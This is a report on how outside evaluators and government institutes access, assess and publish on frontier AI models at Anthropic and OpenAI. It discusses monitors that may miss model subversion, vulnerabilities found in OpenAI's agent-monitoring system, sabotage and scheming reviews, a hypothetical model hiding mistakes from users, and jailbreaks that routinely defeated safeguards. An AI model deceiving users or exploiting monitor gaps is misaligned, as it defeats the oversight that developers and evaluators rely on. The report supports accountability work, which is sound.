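News reports disagree about whether METR is barred from seeing customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, or only from publishing them. Reuters described all three as off limits to METR, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that employees may not share them. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, published the same day, treats them as grounds for redaction and mentions only "certain" details of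 architecture. If METR can see a model's design, it can take the design into account when it judges the risk, even if it can't publish it. Otherwise, it has to trust Anthropic that nothing important is there.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has not named an evaluator for the second tier. It says its partnerships other than METR's, including one with Faculty, are at an early stage. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face.

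The closest thing to a rule for moving up a tier is Anthropic's statement to SecureBio that it would consider expanding the nonprofit's access and publication rights after the current review. Anthropic did not say what SecureBio would have to show, so an evaluator in that position might reasonably wonder whether a harsh review would hurt its chances.

METR's history is somewhat reassuring that an evaluator can criticize a developer without losing access. Before it had people inside Anthropic, METR reviewed the section on AI research and development in the company's February risk report. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models that was too small and poorly framed to show much about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the widest access of any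 evaluator. This is a single case, and METR is much better known than most evaluators, so Anthropic had more to lose by shutting it out.

### What OpenAI agreed to share

OpenAI has not announced any tiers. It agrees on a scope with each evaluator and then provides the access it considers necessary for that scope. METR is working with both companies, so the evaluator's competence can't explain the difference.

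| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Internal systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models and checkpoints |
| Records | Nearly everything employees know, apart from the exclusions | Selected records that bear on each assessment |
| Staff | Encouraged to share as they would with colleagues | Approved contacts; Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking in substance to others |
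| Internal Slack | Not specified | No access |
| Further access | Not specified | Transluce can ask, and OpenAI decides |
| Material withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | From Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |

OpenAI gives each party fairly generous access within its scope. Apollo will get both public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of what the company changed during training. It will also see the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. METR can sample checkpoints from the one training run it is examining and read that run's monitoring records and the records of the model's attempts at tasks. Transluce will get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI only uses internally, and many transcripts from earlier training and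 evaluation runs. A customer or an ordinary outside tester would see very little of this.

The restrictions on staff are harder to defend. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. An employee worried about something that management would prefer to keep quiet is unlikely to come forward on those terms. According to thezvi, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees even more reluctant.

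The lack of Slack access could affect results as well. One claim Apollo has to assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Employees who see a model do something odd will often mention it to a colleague first, and Apollo won't be able to search those messages. It will have the behaviour the monitors flagged, but part of its job is to find out whether the monitors miss things.

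Assessors can ask OpenAI to let them speak to people who aren't on the list, and Transluce can request further access as its work goes on. OpenAI decides, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is a useful check because a pattern of refusals would become public even if the withheld material did not.

### Is this what Altman promised?

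The November agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman pledged. Transluce, one of the signatories, wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, although it had obtained information that outside evaluators don't usually get. thezvi agreed, pointing to the short pilots, the missing Slack access and the limits on whom assessors could talk to. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly walk back.

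OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described the assessors' access as "deep" and said it covered the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims. OpenAI has not claimed that assessors see what employees see. The company also told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet.

The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI had to work out its own security and confidentiality procedures, but not the gap between the pledge and the agreements. Altman had already named an OpenAI employee's access as the benchmark, and the company knows what its employees can see. Anthropic had also announced a version much closer to that benchmark a month earlier, without waiting for a standard.

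The better defence is that this is only a start. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 is supposed to have broader and deeper access, and a company that has never had outsiders working among its researchers may want to try a small version first. But OpenAI has not said that the programme will lead to employee-level access. ITPro reported that OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi thought the agreements might well satisfy the accord, but saw OpenAI's failure to mention Altman's pledge as a sign that the company was retreating from that pledge.

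The evaluators accepted less access than they had asked for. A 1 October post, listed beneath Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), argued that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify four claims about scheming. In November, Apollo settled for four months of access to a selection of models. An evaluator that refuses such an offer gets no access, so several evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms in advance.

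### The terms evaluators want in common

According to Transluce's *Governance*, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard and checklist for independent evaluations, in December 2025. METR, SecureBio and Transluce adopted it early. The standard covers access, information, control and conflicts of interest.

AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. Charnock and colleagues point out that the standard does not specify when each method of access is necessary. What counts as sufficient also depends on the question, so a developer can satisfy the clause without widening access by agreeing only to a very narrow question. OpenAI's terms could meet this requirement even though they fall well short of Altman's pledge.

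The information clause recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, system prompts, the results of the developer's own evaluations, and information about the training process, the training data and the system's vulnerabilities. With all of this, an evaluator can check whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it was instructed to refuse.

Under section 2.2, the developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this would not rule out control by a rival, which might gain from an unfavourable result. His example is Goodfire, which is now working inside OpenAI and took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under section 2.4(3), but the stake alone would not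 breach section 2.2. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

The rest of section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Item 5 covers whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. That wording excludes people who have just left the company, recent consultants and people with a job offer. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Scientific journals often ask about interests from the past several years. PNAS, for instance, asks about the previous 48 months.

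Bak-Coleman is right that the wording is too narrow, and adding a look-back period and a question about job talks would be easy. He also complains that AEF-1 can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluation. That is harder to fix with a disclosure form, since every evaluator that hopes to return has the same conflict.

The Forum's September letter went much further on access. It asked developers to give embedded evaluators the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. It also asked that evaluators be able to talk candidly and one-to-one with relevant staff. The letter made exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. The signatories also wanted evaluators protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, if their methods or conclusions displeased the company.

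OpenAI's agreements clearly fall short of this measure. Anthropic's agreement comes close, but it excludes legal material and model architecture. The letter's exceptions allow this only if Anthropic's own risk assessors can't see them either.

In October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR called on developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. In another passage from that month, on evaluating unreleased models and quoted by Mother Jones, METR wrote that outsiders running independent experiments should ideally get about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who works on similar questions. This would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

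A developer can give an evaluator the same access as the staff who would study the same question. This is more useful than employee-level access in general, because employees don't all have the same permissions. The published description of METR's access at OpenAI mentions checkpoints, task records and monitoring records, but not training code. OpenAI includes source code in its general list of resources for assessors, so METR may get some of it.

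### Can six people cover a company?

Even complete access would not solve the problem of having too few reviewers. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and a process developed over decades. He expected METR's team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the company's documents and to leave some things unreviewed.

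Krell is commenting from outside, but the experience of small teams largely supports his view. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and far more material than they could read. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. AI tools may improve, but they are currently a poor substitute for more people.

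METR's published reviews of Anthropic are also narrow. METR lists an October review of the August risk report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, and a November review of the section on automated research. SecureBio is reviewing a third part. At that rate, it takes several evaluators just to cover what is in one report, without checking what the company left out.

Small teams can still find serious problems if they have the right access, a manageable question and enough time. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

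This gives OpenAI a reasonable argument for narrow scopes, since a few evaluators with a specific question may learn more than the same few examining the whole company. But if the developer chooses the question and sets the scope beforehand, it knows which parts of the company they won't examine. When six people can look almost anywhere, the developer can't predict which records they will check, and they can follow up on anything unexpected.

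It makes sense to add evaluators as access widens, and Krell also recommends adding them as models become more capable. Until that happens, a favourable report from six people is evidence only about the areas they examined. METR said in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its report on Anthropic would describe the scope, access and limitations of its work.

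## What the parties may tell each other and the public

The contract between an embedded evaluator and a developer largely determines who learns what the evaluator finds. For example, an evaluator might find that one of the developer's unreleased models has been hiding mistakes from its users. The developer's engineers could use the finding to fix the model, the board might want to know why staff had missed the problem, and other evaluators might want to look for the same behaviour elsewhere. Officials and the public would also have an interest in the finding.

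The parties have no standard contract. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed for how embedded evaluators "should report what they find". According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open in them by mid-October.

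### Inside the evaluator

An evaluator's own confidentiality rules are the first limit on who hears about a finding. METR, which published an outline of its rules in February 2026, sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels cover its relationships with developers, policy work and funding as well as its access to models. Under the strictest rules, which apply to unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved may know what a model can do, when METR is testing it and which company made it.

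When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the people evaluating the model can generate or read its answers, and they work on a private copy of METR's analysis code. New employees practise handling sensitive questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

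METR's staff may not base comments about developers on non-public information. They can point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no laboratory is close to being able to do a certain task. METR also warns them against confirming that it lacks access to something, since a listener could then work out by elimination what it does have access to.

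METR has good reason to be this careful, because it holds the secrets of several rival companies and could lose the trust of all of them if it leaked any. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. But the same rules make coordination harder. If Apollo Research asked METR whether it had also been offered a particular unreleased model, METR's staff could not safely answer, even if the answer was no.

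### To the developer and its board

The developer usually hears about a finding first, and no published term prevents this. OpenAI has the right to receive Transluce's report before its release. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Telling the developer early gives it time to fix the problem, but also time to argue about the wording. METR tried to limit such arguments in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company first received a private report about itself. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent all four a draft of the public report, making clear that it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It then made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

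A finding that embarrasses management also needs to reach somebody above management. Transluce's full report, including results that the public can't see, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's executives therefore can't keep an unwelcome passage from the committee by calling it confidential. This safeguard still depends on the committee, because Transluce's published terms don't require it to respond to the findings, act on them or make any of them public.

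Other evaluators may not have this route. The disclosure terms that thezvi quotes for Apollo don't mention the board, and neither do press accounts of METR's agreement with Anthropic.

### Between evaluators

Suppose six outside parties are dealing with one developer. OpenAI's four embedded assessors and the British and American testing institutes would make six. They have six links to the developer, one each, but 15 possible links to one another. Each of n parties can pair up with n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice:

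n(n − 1)/2 = (6 × 5)/2 = 15

A seventh party would add one link to the developer and six possible links to the other parties, bringing the number of possible links between parties to 21. Ten parties would have 45 possible links between them.

The developer can prevent all 15 pairs of outside parties from sharing confidential findings with only six confidentiality agreements, one with each party. Each agreement bars that party from telling any of the others what it found. The parties don't have to agree to the overall arrangement or even know about each other's contracts. They can still discuss methods and anything already public, but only the developer can compare all six sets of findings.

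Only one of the 15 links is known to have been used to share test results. In 2024, the British institute shared its results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its US counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The published terms for the other 14 links don't cover such sharing. Transluce's terms don't cover sharing findings with other evaluators, and neither do the terms quoted for Apollo or the press accounts of Anthropic's three tiers of access.

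Evaluators probably need OpenAI's consent to compare confidential findings. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information from its report, and that right would protect OpenAI much less if Transluce could share the same information with Apollo first. No published clause settles the question, but an evaluator would be unwise to take that as permission.

Transluce may find weaknesses in tests that Apollo is relying on. If the two were not allowed to talk to each other, Apollo would have to hear about the weaknesses from OpenAI or wait for Transluce's public report, which will leave out anything about internal-only models.

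One argument for keeping evaluators apart is that every additional person who knows a secret might leak it. Another is that two teams' agreement is better evidence if they worked separately, since a mistake by one can mislead the other if they talk. But this second argument is a reason to wait until each team has drafted its conclusions. Comparing them after that would do little harm to the teams' independence.

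The developer could reopen all 15 links between the six parties as easily as it closed them, by adding a clause to each party's agreement that lets the party discuss its findings with others cleared to see the same material. The developer would still control who had clearance, but it would no longer have to pass on each finding itself.

One evaluator can also bring findings together by studying several companies, as METR did in its four-company pilot. But METR tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety", and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR said it made these choices because it needed strong working relationships with the companies.

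### To governments

An evaluator that finds something alarming might want to warn officials before its report is ready. The published terms do not cover briefing a government, or what an evaluator should do if a court or legislature demands an unredacted report. These omissions are serious because waiting for an agreed public version would do the most harm when a danger is urgent.

Evaluators have contacts in government. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST and to a California task force on cybersecurity. It is also partnering with the British institute and giving technical help to the European AI Office. Its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about the Hugging Face incident to the U.S. Senate on 30 September, a month after METR published its report on the incident. These contacts don't establish whether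 METR may pass on what it learns under contract. Under its confidentiality policy, staff are to support their comments on developers with public information only.

The published terms also don't entitle California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, to the unredacted report that the board committee will receive. He might get it by using his legal powers, but he can't count on Transluce being free to give it to him.

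### To the public

A developer whose approval is required to publish a report can block the entire report, while one with only a right to redact can remove passages but leaves the evaluator to decide whether to publish the rest. The table compares the terms for six kinds of engagement.

| Engagement | Who decides whether to publish | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
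|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve | Potentially anything | METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post |
| METR's four-company pilot | METR | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted redactions it considered highly relevant |
| Anthropic's first tier | Anthropic must approve | Potentially anything | Not specified |
| Anthropic's second and third tiers | The evaluator | Redacted passages, in narrow categories for METR | It can challenge redactions publicly |
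| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo | Confidential information; unconfirmed statements by staff | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Terms have generally become more generous to evaluators, but not steadily. METR published its four-company report in May 2026 without needing the companies' approval, and called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. A month later, METR again needed OpenAI's approval, this time for its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

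Each company in the May pilot could also withdraw silently, for any reason, at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information. A company that disliked its private report could have left without readers learning that it had taken part. METR offered this option to get companies to join, which is understandable for a first attempt. If the option became permanent, it would bias the public record towards companies with less to hide.

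The right to redact can be broad or narrow. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can remove only narrowly defined material, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists as customer data, information protected by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. CNA's report puts "such as" before similar categories, so the list may not be complete. But Anthropic's right to redact is still much narrower than OpenAI's under its agreement with Transluce, where the phrase "other non-public information" could describe nearly everything that makes an embedded assessment worth doing.

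Apollo's terms limit OpenAI's reasons for a redaction rather than the kind of material it can redact. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This protects Apollo from crude censorship. But an unfavourable finding about internal systems will almost always rest on confidential evidence, so OpenAI could want that evidence removed both because it is confidential and because the finding is unfavourable. The rule would be harder to apply in such a dispute, and Apollo might end up publishing its conclusion without the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader.

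Transluce also can't publish results about any model that OpenAI uses only internally, though its staff will examine at least one. It is unclear from the published terms whether Transluce could publish those results after OpenAI had released the model. The restriction is awkward because the programme is meant to focus on training and internal use. If Transluce found the model in the opening example, OpenAI and the board committee would learn about it without the public being told.

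OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased products secret from competitors. A narrower rule could protect that interest by keeping a model's name, design and commercial capabilities confidential, while allowing Transluce to report, for example, that it had found deception that OpenAI's tests missed.

### When an employee is the source

Under its agreement, Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that it has a process for providing statements about what assessors learn informally.

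Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring alarm went unanswered for several days. If Apollo finds the alarm and the delayed response in the monitoring records, it doesn't need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, though OpenAI can still ask for redactions. If the relevant records are outside the agreed scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, which OpenAI can decline to give.

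Some check on employees' remarks is reasonable, because people misremember, speculate and repeat rumours, and an attestation is better evidence than a casual anonymous comment. But the rule makes OpenAI the judge of testimony about its own conduct. Before that, OpenAI also approves which staff can speak freely to Apollo and agrees on which records Apollo can see. Apollo will therefore find allegations against management the hardest information to obtain, check and publish.

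The right to disclose a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, because declining several attestations in one report would look bad. But the quoted terms don't specify how much Apollo could reveal about the unconfirmed information. Readers could learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something without learning whether it was trivial or very serious.

### Objecting to a redaction

Several of these agreements let evaluators tell readers that something is missing. METR can publicly describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether METR thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material. Apollo can explain how redactions affect both its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce can disclose if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

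These rights make it riskier for a developer to abuse redactions, because a respected evaluator could accuse it of hiding something important. They work only if the evaluator is willing to complain. In the four-company pilot, METR told readers that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions unless the report noted otherwise. It also said that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any such note, and that it had set "a relatively high bar" for resisting redactions. The assurance was probably honest, but it relied on METR's subjective judgment, and METR acknowledged that its relationships with the companies had affected such decisions.

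A published complaint comes too late to change the report, so an evaluator also needs a way to appeal before publication. Under its terms, Transluce first takes a disagreement about access, redactions or other conditions to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

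The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, according to Transluce, but it is still part of the organisation under examination, and Transluce has no outside arbitrator to turn to. Although OpenAI has only a right to "request" redactions, Transluce apparently expects these requests to have force, since it describes the provision as an important restriction that could prevent it from sharing all its evidence. The published terms don't specify whose view prevails if the two still disagree after the committee has considered the matter. The terms quoted for Apollo and those reported for METR at Anthropic don't mention an appeal.

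### How METR reported evidence that readers could not see

Even when no redaction is disputed, evaluators often have to rely on evidence they can't publish. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR has marked the places where such evidence influenced its conclusions.

METR developed the practice in an October 2025 pilot, when it reviewed a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR (2025) listed three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The documents included the unredacted report and a draft review of it by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

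In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted version. It published two versions of its review, each with an appendix explaining how it had worked and how the versions differed. The full text of the review, METR (2026), also gave readers METR's assessment of Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including the amount and type of material removed and whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic had given publicly.

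That May, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists as evidence a version of the section that included five passages Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In its verdict, METR said it would probably have disagreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed in the end because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. Readers could therefore see that Anthropic's case was weak even though its conclusion was probably right, and they could check some of the deciding evidence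 themselves.

Marking which evidence is non-public makes an evaluator's reasoning easier to follow, but it can't show that the evaluator interpreted that evidence correctly. The best check would be for a second evaluator to examine the same material, which requires the developer to give the second evaluator access or let the first share it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are unlikely to help an evaluator if they fear losing their jobs for it. OpenAI fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

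OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed in full. The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It alleged a breach of trust that went beyond what they had described in an open letter. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. A spokesperson also told CNBC that the violations involved both accessing and handling sensitive company information.

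Korbak and Balesni gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He received no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He suspected another motive, because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

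Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the researchers' letter, as reported in the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. In her public post, Wang did not describe her own exit this way, but she warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

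No one disputes the dismissals or that Korbak's job included dealing with METR. But OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, who received it or what each person did wrong, and no public record confirms what the company told Korbak and Balesni when it dismissed them. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about particular material, and a company can enforce such a rule more harshly against people it finds troublesome. The public evidence doesn't show whether either happened here.

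The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but so far it has not. METR published the results of its work on OpenAI's monitoring system later in October, and OpenAI included METR in the November agreements, though on a narrower question than METR had proposed.

The effect on other employees is harder to measure. Balesni described former colleagues who were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI replied that it encourages debate about safety and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. But the company has not explained what the three did, so employees who have only its public statement can't tell which mistakes it would forgive.

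## Governments testing the same model together

In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding for their AI Safety Institutes to develop tests together, share information about models' capabilities and risks, and explore exchanging staff. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, they also intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This arrangement is closer than that of private evaluators, who usually examine a developer under separate contracts and may have no right to compare what they find. The American institute, US AISI, later became CAISI.

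By the end of that year they had jointly tested two models that were not yet public, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The agreement and the access window

The institutes also needed the developers' consent, because a memorandum between governments doesn't oblige a company to hand over a model. In August 2024 US AISI reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their new models before and after release, as described in Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST, US AISI's parent agency, announced that it would give the companies feedback on safety in close collaboration with the British institute, so both companies knew from the start that a second government would be involved.

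Each developer then opened its model to the institutes for a limited period before release. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described what their staff did with the time:

1. They ran early versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that could make the model seem less capable than it was.
2. They corrected the prompts and the test environments.
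3. They ran the full tests.
4. They reviewed the results, fixed a small number of bugs in the tasks and wrote a report.

The practice tasks have to be different from the test tasks. The AI Security Institute has warned that tuning prompts on the same tasks used to measure a model can make the model look more capable than it is.

The o1 test needed an extra round because OpenAI had supplied an early version that often made mistakes when it used software tools or formatted its answers. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but problems remained after the full run, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. Getting the model to work left them less of an already short window for testing it. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored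 higher. The version they tested also lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one.

### The same subjects, with different tests

Both institutes tested Claude on biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards, but each used its own tests. They worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. The table gives examples from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, with the best score by an existing model for comparison. A jailbreak is an input designed to get around a model's safeguards.

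| Subject | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Multiple-choice research questions, with and without software tools | Tested, but results not published |
| Cyber | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges (best comparison: 35%) | Solved 36% of "apprentice" tasks in a mostly private set of 47 (best comparison: 29%) |
| Software and AI development | Average score of 57% on public tasks (best comparison: 48%) | Solved 66% of private software engineering tasks (best comparison: 64%) |
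| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks worked in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks worked routinely |

The cyber results show why a second set of tests is useful. In the American results, the new Claude looked no better than models already on sale, but in the British results it looked somewhat better. Neither difference is large, the American one amounts to a single challenge out of 40, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. But a government that had seen only one set of results could easily have drawn too firm a conclusion.

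Mixing public and private tasks also helps. Other researchers can repeat public tasks, but a model may have seen the answers during training. That is less likely with private tasks, though outsiders have to trust the institute that wrote them.

The o1 test covered the same subjects except safeguards. US AISI brought in experts from other parts of the American government, a group few private evaluators could assemble. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts and assessed how difficult and realistic the tasks were. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

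### Findings and publication

The institutes gave both developers their initial findings before release, and the developers decided what to do about them.

The public had to wait longer for the results. Anthropic released the new Claude on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results 28 days later. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published 13 days later. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document available to customers on release day, disclosed that two governments had tested a version of the model but did not include the results.

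UK AISI withheld its biology findings both times and did not explain why in the reports. It may have had a good reason, since details of a model's biology capabilities might help someone misuse it, but readers could not compare the two institutes on this subject.

In both reports, the institutes also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or suitable for release. They had measured certain abilities over a short period and were not offering an approval that other governments could rely on.

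### Continuing work in 2025

By 2025 the institutes were testing some safeguards for months at a time and retesting them after each round of fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic described this work in posts on 12 September.

At OpenAI, the two institutes focused on different problems. CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaws it reported within one business day. From May, UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the chain of thought of its safety monitor models. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning suspicious accounts so that it would not interrupt the tests. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

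Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that tries to detect and block jailbreaks, each under its own agreement with the company. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them several early versions, documents on the system's design and known weaknesses, and the scores the classifiers assigned. One government finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of only fixing the specific flaw. Anthropic concluded that testers who work on a system over time find more complex flaws than those who examine it once.

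These arrangements probably did more for security than the 2024 tests, because the developers could fix a flaw and have the same testers try again. But the public learned less from them. In 2024 the institutes published their own reports, with scores and pages on method. The following year, NIST (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mostly referred readers to the companies' posts. Even UK AISI's view that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger appeared in OpenAI's post. The posts also don't show how closely the two institutes worked together. CAISI described the work as a partnership with UK AISI, but the companies mainly described what each institute did with them.

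### When the weights are public

In July 2026 the institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had begun offering the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July, when the public could use the model but not yet download it.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the leading American ones. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It was ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model in June, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. UK AISI and CAISI had tested the American models with their safeguards turned off, so the results compare the models' abilities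 rather than the products customers use.

Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests. They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. UK AISI had already said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were out. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

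Once a developer releases a model's weights, a government with enough computing power can run and retrain the model on its own machines. It doesn't have to negotiate an access window or get the developer's approval to publish its results, and it can repeat a test months later on the same version. Two governments can also compare every output without revealing a company's secrets. Joint testing is therefore easiest to practise on open-weight models, especially for countries whose institutes have no agreements with the big American developers.

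The main disadvantage of testing public weights is that the findings come too late to influence the release. If testers discover a dangerous ability, the developer can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded or make those people install a fix. Public weights also don't give a government the developer's internal records or training data, so it may learn what a model does without learning why.

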